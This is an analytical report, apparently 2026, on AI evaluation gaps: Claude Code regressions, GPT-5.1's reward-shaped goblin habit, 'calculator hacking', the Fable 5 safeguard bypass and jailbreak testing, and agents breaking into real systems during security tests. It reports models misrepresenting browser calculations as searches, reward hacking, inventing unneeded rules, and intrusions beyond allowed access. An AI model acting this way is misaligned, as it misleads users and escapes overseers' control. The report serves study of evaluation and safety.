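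Anthropic did not name the evaluation or specify whether the drop was 3% of the earlier score or three percentage points. If it was three points, a programmer who gives Claude 40 tasks a day would see roughly one more failure a day, which is enough to annoy someone over a week but too little to prove anything from a single session. The earlier tests probably missed the drop because of what they covered, since a test that doesn't depend on the model's written working would have shown no loss however often it was repeated. Anthropic also had a reason to look for this effect, because it had linked the length of the model's writing to its performance.

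Users could study the decline by reading their own complete session files, which Anthropic's engineers could not do. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analyzed 6,852 of these files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before acting toward editing files right away. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says her findings closely match the three causes, although the postmortem does not confirm all of her claims. The article also reports that a Reddit user confirmed the instructions to be brief had stayed in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. That would contradict the postmortem, but the article does not explain how the user checked.

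### How far the 2025 remedies helped

In September 2025 Anthropic promised evaluations that would better distinguish working systems from broken ones, continuous tests on the systems customers use, and better tools for tracing complaints without reading private conversations. Seven months later it again said that complaints had been hard to distinguish from normal variation and that its evaluations had not reproduced the problem at first.

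| Promise in 2025 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| More sensitive evaluations | Weeks of tests missed the effect of the length limit, and a broader set found it |
| Continuous tests on live systems | Anthropic quickly ruled out its API and servers, but its tests did not initially reproduce the faults in Claude Code |
| Faster tracing of complaints | Anthropic began investigating in early March and published the causes on April 23 |

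If Anthropic's account is accurate, it quickly ruled out its servers as the cause of the 2026 complaints, a real improvement on 2025, when it needed weeks to find the faults there. No chip or routing fault contributed to the 2026 complaints, as one would expect if the company's remedies had worked where it applied them. The remedies did less for the product layer, where a new default or a line in a prompt can cause much the same complaints. xAI's promises after Grok's prompt incident of May 2025 had a similar gap.

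In April 2026, Anthropic promised to change how it tests and releases its product. More staff will use the public version of Claude Code, and every change to its system prompt must pass a broad set of evaluations for each model. The company will also gradually introduce any change that might reduce intelligence, with a waiting period to check for problems. These measures are well suited to problems like the length limit and the deletion bug. They might not have prevented the lower default, because Anthropic had the right test result but misjudged how much users would mind.

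Complaints about long tasks returned in November 2026. Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic executive, attributed some of them to "excess caution", according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). He said Claude invents extra rules during a task and keeps following them when they no longer help. Anthropic saw this in Fable 5, in Opus 5.5 and in its own internal work. It seems more like a habit of the models than a serving fault, but a user who gets a bad result after three hours can't easily tell which one caused it. Users had also become more suspicious because Anthropic had placed undisclosed limits on Fable 5 during its first days in June.

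### Whether loss of quality belongs in a system card

The system cards for the models affected in 2025 came out before the faults began, so they could not have described them. Anthropic could have described the conditions under which it tested the models, and in its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave a good deal of this information. It stated that high was the default effort and that it had obtained most of its main results at the maximum setting. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of practical work in a computer's command line, it gave scores at several settings:

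| Effort | Terminal-Bench 2.0 score |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 65.4% |
| Medium | 61.1% |
| Low | 55.1% |

A careful reader in March could have used these figures to estimate roughly how much the new default might reduce performance. More effort does not always help, though. On MCP-Atlas, another test of tool use, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum. The card also shows that prompts can affect scores. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, rose from 80.8% to 81.4% when Anthropic told it to use tools as much as possible, test its work and explore the code thoroughly.

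Anthropic could also have tested Opus 4.6 inside Claude Code with its default settings, or published how much the scores differed between kinds of chip. It has since made a similar comparison for safety. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic compared the model on its consumer site, which uses a system prompt, with the same model through the API without one, and found that the prompt's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

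There is a reasonable case for leaving later faults out of a model's card. Anthropic describes the card for Opus 4.8, published five weeks after the second postmortem, as a report on tests it ran before release. In the card for Opus 4.1, Anthropic explained that its policy on catastrophic risk required it to repeat tests only if a model was notably more capable or had received six months' worth of further improvements. Misrouted requests meet neither condition. A card that listed every server problem would soon be unreadable, and Anthropic already reports service faults on its status page. When about 10% of requests to several Claude models failed on June 16, 2026, the company reported the problem and its end there within about two hours, as Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows.

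A failed request is easy to count because the server returns an error. A request that produces a poor answer looks like a success, so a status page will not show the problem until someone discovers it. Customers use the scores in system cards to choose a model, and Anthropic keeps those scores accurate to a fraction of a point. On March 6, 2026, two days after it lowered the default setting in Claude Code, Anthropic reduced Opus 4.6's score on a web-research test from 83.97% to 83.73%. Its list of corrections up to that date does not mention the new default. The omission did not make the card wrong, since the API default was still high, but the lower setting probably mattered more to most programmers than the corrected score. A commenter quoted by InfoQ made a similar objection, writing that it "feels deceptive" to change a prompt after publishing benchmarks that used an older version.

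The argument for including these faults is strongest where they could affect safety as well as quality. Peter Mühlbacher of the AI company FutureSearch found that the effort setting in Claude's 4.6 models also affects how thoroughly they check results and whether they follow instructions in the system prompt. Some of those instructions may be about safety. An agent that has lost its earlier reasoning might likewise have no record of why it decided not to delete a file. Anthropic did not report in either postmortem whether the faults had changed how Claude handled dangerous requests or risky actions, so readers don't know if its safety results still applied to the product during those weeks.

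The card could state the test conditions, including effort, system prompt and product, and link to a dated log of later changes. Anthropic would then need to rerun safety tests only when a change could plausibly affect their results. With this arrangement, a Claude Code user in March 2026 could have seen that the default effort was now medium, while most of the published scores came from the maximum setting. It would not have revealed the compiler bug any sooner.

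## Unintended habits in GPT-5.1 and its successors

OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released on November 12, 2025, had two problems that came from training, whereas the Claude faults came from how Anthropic ran its models. GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins and similar creatures unusually often, and it sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. OpenAI had accidentally rewarded both habits, and they persisted in later models.

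### How a personality reward favored goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not publish the starting rates. It thinks the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, and at the time it did not find the numbers especially alarming.

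The creatures usually appeared in metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collects examples users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in answers using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt called for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so on average they had about 78 times as many per answer as other responses.

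A playful prompt might explain part of this difference, but mentions had also grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training contributed. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to give answers with either word higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, compared with about half if the words had made no difference to the scores.

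OpenAI did not disclose how many datasets it examined or how large the advantage was. Even a small advantage can matter, because training applies it repeatedly. Suppose one Nerdy answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and each round of training raises the odds of a mention by 5%. After 100 rounds, the odds are about 131 times as high (1.05^100), and roughly 12% of answers mention a goblin.

OpenAI rewarded goblin comparisons unintentionally. It wanted playful language, and comparing something to a goblin is an easy way to sound playful. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI does not specify whether people or another model produced them. For GPT-4o's sycophantic update, by contrast, OpenAI identified users' thumbs-up ratings as a likely source of the problem.

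### How the habit spread to other answers

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were in other answers. To find out why, the company measured how often the model mentioned goblins at different points in training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers that mentioned a goblin had risen from 1% to 4%, the share of ordinary answers that did might have risen from 0.01% to about 0.04%. That share would still be small, but ChatGPT writes so many ordinary answers that users would see many goblins in them.

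This kind of spread is possible because the model uses the same weights for every personality, so training that makes a phrase more likely under one prompt can also make it more likely under others. The model could learn to mention goblins only when using the Nerdy personality, but training does little to encourage this if nothing lowers the model's score for mentioning them elsewhere.

Model-written training data then reinforced the habit. As OpenAI describes it, the process is a loop:

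1. The reward favors playful answers, and some of these contain goblins.
2. The model produces more answers of this kind during training.
3. OpenAI uses some of the model's answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers.
4. The model learns from these examples to mention goblins even more readily.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. If a developer deletes the faulty reward but keeps the examples it produced, the next model can still learn the habit by imitating them.

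OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company says only that the evidence "suggests" it. Two rates that rise together may have a common cause, such as another reward signal that favored creatures under every prompt. OpenAI could have tested this by training two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, but it reported no such experiment.

Outside researchers can set up a more controlled version of such a habit. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which studies how habits learned in one context carry over to others, includes a set of goblin examples made for this purpose. To make them, the researchers had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer 10,000 user messages from a public training set. They prompted it with the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and an instruction to always include a goblin, then kept only the answers that did. In one example, a user asks for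 the time in Perth and receives some "ancient wisdom of the goblins". Researchers who plant a habit know which examples contain it, so they can trace its spread more easily than OpenAI could in a full training run.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward signal from training and filtered out examples containing creature words. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even without the Nerdy prompt. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the personality.

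Employees noticed the problem as soon as they started testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the model to draw a unicorn out of text characters, the result looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI added a Codex instruction telling the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

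The instruction suppressed the habit in Codex but did not remove it from the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who want "to let the creatures run free".

OpenAI therefore knew about the habit before it released GPT-5.5 in late April. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that users found the instruction within about a week of the release. Wired covered it on April 28, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day. Engadget suggests that the public attention prompted the explanation. Without that attention, users might have waited longer to learn that the instruction in their coding assistant, which looked like a joke, was a fix for a training error.

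### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1's other habit, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", was to use its browser tool as a calculator but behave as though it had performed a search. This was more serious because it could mislead users about where an answer came from.

Suppose a user asks what a family of four in Leeds pays for water each year. The model takes a price per person from its training data, uses the browser tool to multiply it by four, and answers as if it had looked up the cost. The arithmetic is correct, but the price may be several years out of date, and the model has given the user a reason to trust it.

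OpenAI defines deception as an answer that "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". Calculator hacking meets this definition because the model presented a calculation as a search. The definition doesn't require an intention to mislead, which would be very hard to establish in a language model. Some people may still find "deception" a strong word for this behavior. The harm is small if the user only wanted the result of a sum, but greater if the user relies on a search that never took place.

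OpenAI classifies the habit as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. A model rewarded for passing software tests, for instance, may edit the tests instead of fixing the program. OpenAI first discussed calculator hacking in December 2025 on its alignment research blog, in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, by Williams, Raymond and Carroll. It returned to the subject in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, published on June 16, 2026, and in an accompanying paper. Neither later account identifies the training error that rewarded the false searches.

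In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used an AI grader to measure how common the habit was in ChatGPT conversations with the Thinking versions of later models. They found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 by GPT-5.4. The rate more than tripled between the two models, although OpenAI had known about the habit for months by then.

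OpenAI shows GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking in a chart without printing the number, but describes it as the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the series. A printed figure for GPT-5.4 gives a rough lower limit. That model presented information as true, despite signs in its reasoning that it was not, in 322 of every 100,000 replies, or about one in 310. Calculator hacking probably affected a larger share of GPT-5.1's replies.

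The habit appeared in one reply in 310, so a random sample of 1,000 replies would have about a 96% chance of containing at least one case. Rarity therefore doesn't explain why the habit reached users. Someone who reads only the answers would see a normal sentence with a plausible number in it. To find the fault, a checker must compare the answer with the record of what the model did in the browser.

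### What the GPT-5.1 card covered

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a short supplement to the GPT-5 card, reports tests covering disallowed content, mental health, emotional reliance, jailbreaks, harmful requests with images, and dangerous capabilities. It has no section on deception, no test of how the model uses tools, and no mention of goblins or calculator hacking.

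The missing section is surprising because OpenAI had included one in the GPT-5 card three months earlier. It included one again a month later in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2 and also gives figures for GPT-5.1.

| Model | Deceptive answers when the browser is broken | Deceptive answers in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 11% | Slightly above 1.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 9.4% | 7.7% |
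| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 9.1% | 1.6% |

In the broken-browser test, OpenAI asks the model questions that require a search but makes every browser call return an error. The model fails if it invents an answer instead of admitting the problem. GPT-5.1 did about as well as the models before and after it, so this result would have reassured readers if OpenAI had published it in November. The test could not have exposed calculator hacking, because that requires a working browser.

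OpenAI used AI monitors to read the models' reasoning in large samples of real traffic from A/B tests, and found that GPT-5.1 was deceptive almost five times as often as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1's rate of 7.7% covers every kind of deception, including made-up citations, overconfidence and false claims about background work. OpenAI doesn't mention calculator hacking in this part of the card, so readers can't tell how much of the total it accounted for.

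OpenAI probably could have measured this before it released GPT-5.1. The GPT-5 card already had a section on monitoring a model's reasoning for deception, where OpenAI warned that models can learn in reinforcement learning to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI also had real conversations to examine, since it reported early A/B results on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in the GPT-5.1 card. If it had run its deception monitors on those conversations, it would very likely have seen a sharp rise from GPT-5.

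OpenAI has not said whether it did so. Either it left an important result out of the card, or it skipped a check that it had considered worth reporting in August. Either way, readers learned how deceptive GPT-5.1 was only from its successor's card, where OpenAI used the number to show that GPT-5.2 was better. Omitting the goblins is much easier to excuse, since OpenAI apparently noticed them only after the launch and they did no obvious harm.

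### A detection in hindsight

OpenAI now presents calculator hacking as a success for deployment simulation, its method of replaying past conversations through an unreleased model. The June post is inconsistent about the timing. OpenAI writes in one passage that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", and in another that it "would have surfaced" the behavior.

GPT-5.1 had been in use for months when Williams and colleagues published their study, and they describe their work on that model as retrospective. They replayed older conversations through GPT-5.1 and concluded that an automated check of its replies would have found its habit of false searches. Their work did not prevent any of those searches. The researchers call the result "limited positive evidence" because it rests on a single, fairly common behavior. OpenAI had also known about the habit since at least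 December, so finding it is less impressive than discovering something new.

### From a harmless habit to a harmful one

Most evaluations start from a list of things that could go wrong. Any such list is incomplete, and a faulty reward can produce a habit that isn't on it. Before November 2025, for example, a tester would have had little obvious reason to count a model's mentions of goblins.

A developer can close some of these gaps by comparing two models without deciding in advance what to look for. For example, a program could count every word in the old and new models' answers to the same prompts. Suppose "goblin" appears in one out of 10,000 answers from the old model, and 175% more often in the new one. With 100,000 answers from each model, the program would find the word about 10 times in the old model's answers and 27 times in the new model's. This difference is easy to overlook,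 because in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, chance alone would produce equally striking differences for around 200 of them. With a million answers from each model, the counts would be about 100 and 275, and the word would stand out.

Someone must then decide that the result matters. OpenAI had its 175% figure soon after it launched GPT-5.1 but did not connect the goblin habit to the Nerdy personality until GPT-5.4, which was too late to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5.

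The same process could spread a more harmful habit. If a developer offered a "confident expert" personality and rewarded answers that sound authoritative, the reward might favor medical answers that leave out doubts. The model could then carry this habit into ordinary conversations, and the developer might use some of those answers to train the next model. OpenAI calls the goblins "a powerful example" of how rewards can shape behavior unexpectedly. The Decoder treats the case as a sign of a deeper problem in training.

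Goblins are a trivial case, and it is fair to object to generalizing from them. Mentions of goblins spread partly because no other reward lowered the score for them, no safety test counted them, and OpenAI's staff found them funny at first. If a model gave instructions for making a weapon, other rewards would lower its score, safety tests would count the instructions, and staff would take them seriously. OpenAI's slow response to the goblins is also weak evidence of how quickly it would act if a model began to give dangerous advice.

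The objection is convincing for harms that developers already test for, but weaker for harmful behavior that is easy to miss, such as calculator hacking. OpenAI had specifically trained GPT-5 to admit when it could not complete a task or when a tool had failed, and it had tests for deception. Even so, false searches became the most common misaligned behavior it measured in the series, and they increased again in GPT-5.4. But OpenAI has not shown that this habit spread from one context to another as the goblins did, so there is still no documented case in the GPT-5 series of a dangerous habit developing and spreading that way.

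Mother Jones compares the goblins with Grok's unprompted remarks about "white genocide", arguing that chatbots should not be so easy to manipulate. The comparison is loose, because xAI blamed an employee's unauthorized change to a prompt, while nobody had tried to make ChatGPT talk about goblins. Access controls can guard against a rogue employee, but they would not have stopped a reward signal that OpenAI's staff had designed and approved.

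The goblin habit was easier to trace than some other habits would be, because OpenAI could find the affected answers by searching for a word. It could then use the same word to find the faulty reward and clean the training data. A word search can't find answers that leave out a necessary doubt. A developer would need a grader that can detect the omission, and that grader could favor confident answers in the same way as the reward that caused the problem.

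## The safeguard bypass found after Claude Fable 5's release

Anthropic knew before it released Claude Fable 5 that people would try to get past the model's safeguards, whereas OpenAI had no particular reason to test GPT-5.1 for goblins. Anthropic asked outside experts to try to bypass the safeguards before the release and published their results in the system card, along with a warning that the safeguards could fail. Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to the model after learning of a bypass found by researchers at Amazon.

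### The suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It offered Mythos 5, without those safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, its program for vetted organizations that defend important software.

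According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got past the safeguards with prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that this was a narrow bypass, not a full jailbreak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick still ordered the suspension in a letter to Amodei.

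The order, an export control, arrived at 5:21 PM Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply and had not been told earlier of a national security threat.

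On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after almost three weeks.

The government has explained little in public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the order has not been published, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which describes it as the first known use of export controls of this kind. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's finding had alarmed the department. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials reacted strongly to a minor finding or had evidence of a danger that Anthropic has not described.

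### How the safeguards block requests

Fable 5's main protection against cyberattacks has two stages. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a safety classifier, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. After a block in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, as with Fable 5.2, and the user sees a notice.

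No classifier can separate attack from defense perfectly, because a programmer who wants to fix security holes in a file can make the same request as one who wants to break into someone else's system. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also weakens jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (harmless) to 100 (certainly harmful), requests become dangerous at about 60, and a user discovers a wording that makes any request score 25 points lower. If the classifier blocks everything above 60, that wording lets through requests with a true score of up to 85, many of which are dangerous. If it blocks everything above 30, the same wording lets through only requests with a true score of up to 55.

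The safeguards also interrupt users' work. At launch, Anthropic said that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, they interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, which Opus 4.8 then finished. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. Some of those tasks may have involved security, but programmers are probably interrupted much more often than the average suggests.

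### What testers found before the release

For the system card, Anthropic had people and AI systems try to get past the safeguards on tasks such as writing ransomware or exploiting a vulnerability. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would likely be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
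| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then sometimes several steps of an attack |
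| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one method, and about five on another | Exploited a Firefox vulnerability and completed some simpler tasks |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Completed no task, but found inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |

None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all harmful cyber tasks at once. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and could not get Fable 5 to answer any harmful request.

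Anthropic acknowledged the weaknesses of the bug bounties in the card. Participants could not automate attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The public bounty used a different model, with a probe trained for that model. In its launch announcement, however, Anthropic wrote only that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in "over 1,000 hours of testing". Someone who read only the announcement would reasonably have assumed that testers had spent those hours on Fable 5.

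The company concluded overall that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. In the announcement, it said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them so slow and costly that they could be detected before anyone used them on a large scale.

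The UK institute's results already gave some reason for doubt, because its testers got answers to single questions within hours. On the day of the release, Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote on X of "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE. In the card, the institute cautioned that its results were interim and that the time it had needed did not show how Fable 5 compared with other models. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it.

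### How serious Amazon's finding was

In its June 30 post, Anthropic sorted jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak lets through a request within the safety margin, or sometimes an ambiguous one. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous behavior, and Anthropic usually rates its severity as low to moderate because an attacker can do little else with it. A universal jailbreak is the most serious kind. Anthropic classed every bypass of Fable 5 reported by then, including Amazon's, as minor.

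Its main evidence is a comparison with weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic named could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. If this is right, Amazon's results would have given an attacker nothing that was not already available elsewhere.

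The comparison is less informative about what else the bypass could have enabled. Weaker models would match Fable 5's results if the researchers tried the bypass only on easy vulnerabilities, even if it also worked on harder ones that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic wrote that the bypass had exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but it did not report trying the bypass on harder vulnerabilities.

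The label "minor" is also slightly generous. Anthropic's diagram of its classifiers lists finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, which is more dangerous than a request in the safety margin. In the diagram's caption, a minor jailbreak stays within the safety margin, but in the main text it can also include some ambiguous requests. Amazon's finding is minor only by the main text's definition, though on the published evidence it was still far from a universal jailbreak.

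AI companies have no agreed way to grade jailbreaks, so Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding, on public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do more than with existing tools, including weaker models | Low for the vulnerabilities in the report |
| Breadth | The technique works for many kinds of attack | Apparently low, since Anthropic describes one kind of behavior |
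| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little skill or few tries | Unknown |
| Discoverability | The technique is well known or easy to obtain | Unknown |

A common scale might have helped in June, when Amodei and the officials argued over whether a narrow bypass justified a suspension. But there would still be the question of who does the scoring. A developer whose product is at risk has an interest in a low score, and a government that relies on the developer's tests can't easily challenge it. Anthropic has promised the US government prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and earlier access to its models and their safeguards, which would let officials run their own tests.

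### Whether the bypass contradicted the card

The bypass fell within the risk that Anthropic had stated. A general warning that safeguards may fail covers almost any later failure, so it deserves much more credit if the report also indicates where failure is likely. The Fable 5 card did this fairly well. ALICE had found inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, and the UK institute had obtained answers about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Amazon's finding was of much the same kind.

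One claim in the card was too strong, however. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, because its classifiers had consistently triggered during the cyber tests. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an exploit, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. These tests measured ability, separately from the jailbreak tests. If someone gets past the classifiers, the more capable Fable 5 answers instead of Opus 4.8, so the conclusion holds only for users who don't evade the safeguards. In the one case that led to the suspension, Opus 4.8 could also do the same work.

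More red teaming before the release might have uncovered Amazon's method, since people outside Anthropic found it so quickly, but it would not have ruled out other bypasses. Anthropic's testers sensibly focused on ways to complete whole attacks, but officials reacted to a bypass that achieved much less. The card included no scale they could use to judge how serious a borderline bypass was.

### The new classifier and its cost

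During the suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique Amazon reported, and it does so in over 99% of cases. Anthropic did not publish a rate for variations of the technique. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Its other defenses include reviewing past traffic for patterns of misuse, which should make repeated attempts easier to notice.

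The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Anthropic accepted this inconvenience to ordinary programmers to address a flaw it considered minor, as part of a settlement with the government, which had taken the product off the market.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that had worried another part enough to suspend the model. But the quotation is from Anthropic's summary, which doesn't include what the center tested or whether it thought the suspension was necessary.

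### Limits that users could not see

In the days before the suspension, users were arguing about a different safeguard, which was meant to stop Fable 5 from helping other companies build advanced language models. Anthropic worried about speeding up developers that might lack comparable safeguards. The original passage in the system card, quoted in Willison (2026), disclosed limits on requests about work such as building training systems and designing AI chips. Unlike the cyber safeguards, these limits would "not be visible to the user".

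Fable 5 would still answer such a request, but less well than it could. Anthropic planned to alter the prompt, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction using steering vectors, or slightly adjust its weights. According to the card, early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures, so such methods can damage an answer more than leaving out some detail would.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations accounted for 0.1% of traffic, the limits would apply to 30% of their requests. The actual percentage may have been lower, because companies that develop AI probably use Claude more than most organizations do.

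According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), critics began objecting within hours of the release. They objected mainly to the secrecy, because an engineer could receive a deliberately weakened answer and spend days looking for a mistake in their own work. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the loss of access "in an under the table fashion" appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" supported the view that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for the same research, which would increase its lead.

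Hidden limits also interfere with independent testing. A researcher who compared several models on AI engineering might conclude that Fable 5 was bad at it, without knowing that Anthropic had limited its performance on those tasks.

On June 10, a day after the release, Anthropic apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", the same words it had used in April about Claude Code's lower default effort. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the company explained that visible safeguards take time to develop because people can probe them, so they must be robust. It said invisible safeguards could be narrower and cause fewer false alarms, which allowed it to release the model sooner. The argument has some merit, because a user who sees every block can rephrase a request until it gets through. But Anthropic had disclosed the limits in the public card, so a determined competitor would have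 known to compare Fable 5's answers with those of another model. Honest users who had not read the card were more likely to be misled.

Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped applying it secretly. It now sends flagged requests to an Opus model and tells the user. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals.

The critics learned about the limits from the system card, which disclosed them in one paragraph of its 319 pages. Anthropic left them out of the launch announcement that most customers would have read. It promised in the announcement to discuss each of Fable 5's new safeguards, but covered only those for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. It also claimed that Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5 in any session without a switch to Opus 4.8. The hidden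 limits involved no switch, so this was apparently untrue of the sessions they affected.

Forethought argues in *Notes on Inference Integrity* that developers should treat guarantees about the running system as seriously as their published training goals, because a company can change a trained model's behavior while it is running. Outsiders would have struggled to detect Fable 5's hidden limits by testing, because Anthropic applied them to about one request in 3,300 and the answers showed no sign of them.

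## Agent intrusions found after the reports were published

Four weeks after Fable 5 returned from its suspension, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during Anthropic's testing, not during customer use. OpenAI's agents also reached outside systems during testing and training. These events matter for evaluation reports because in some cases the developer already had the evidence in its files when it published a model's system card. In others, the intrusion gave readers a reason to revise what they had concluded from a report.

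### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic described three break-ins on July 30, 2026, and a fourth on September 9. Each began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers hide secret information (the flag) in an invented network and ask the model to break in and find it. Irregular, an outside testing firm, built the exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without either company knowing. The models also ran without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, because Anthropic wanted to measure the models' full ability.

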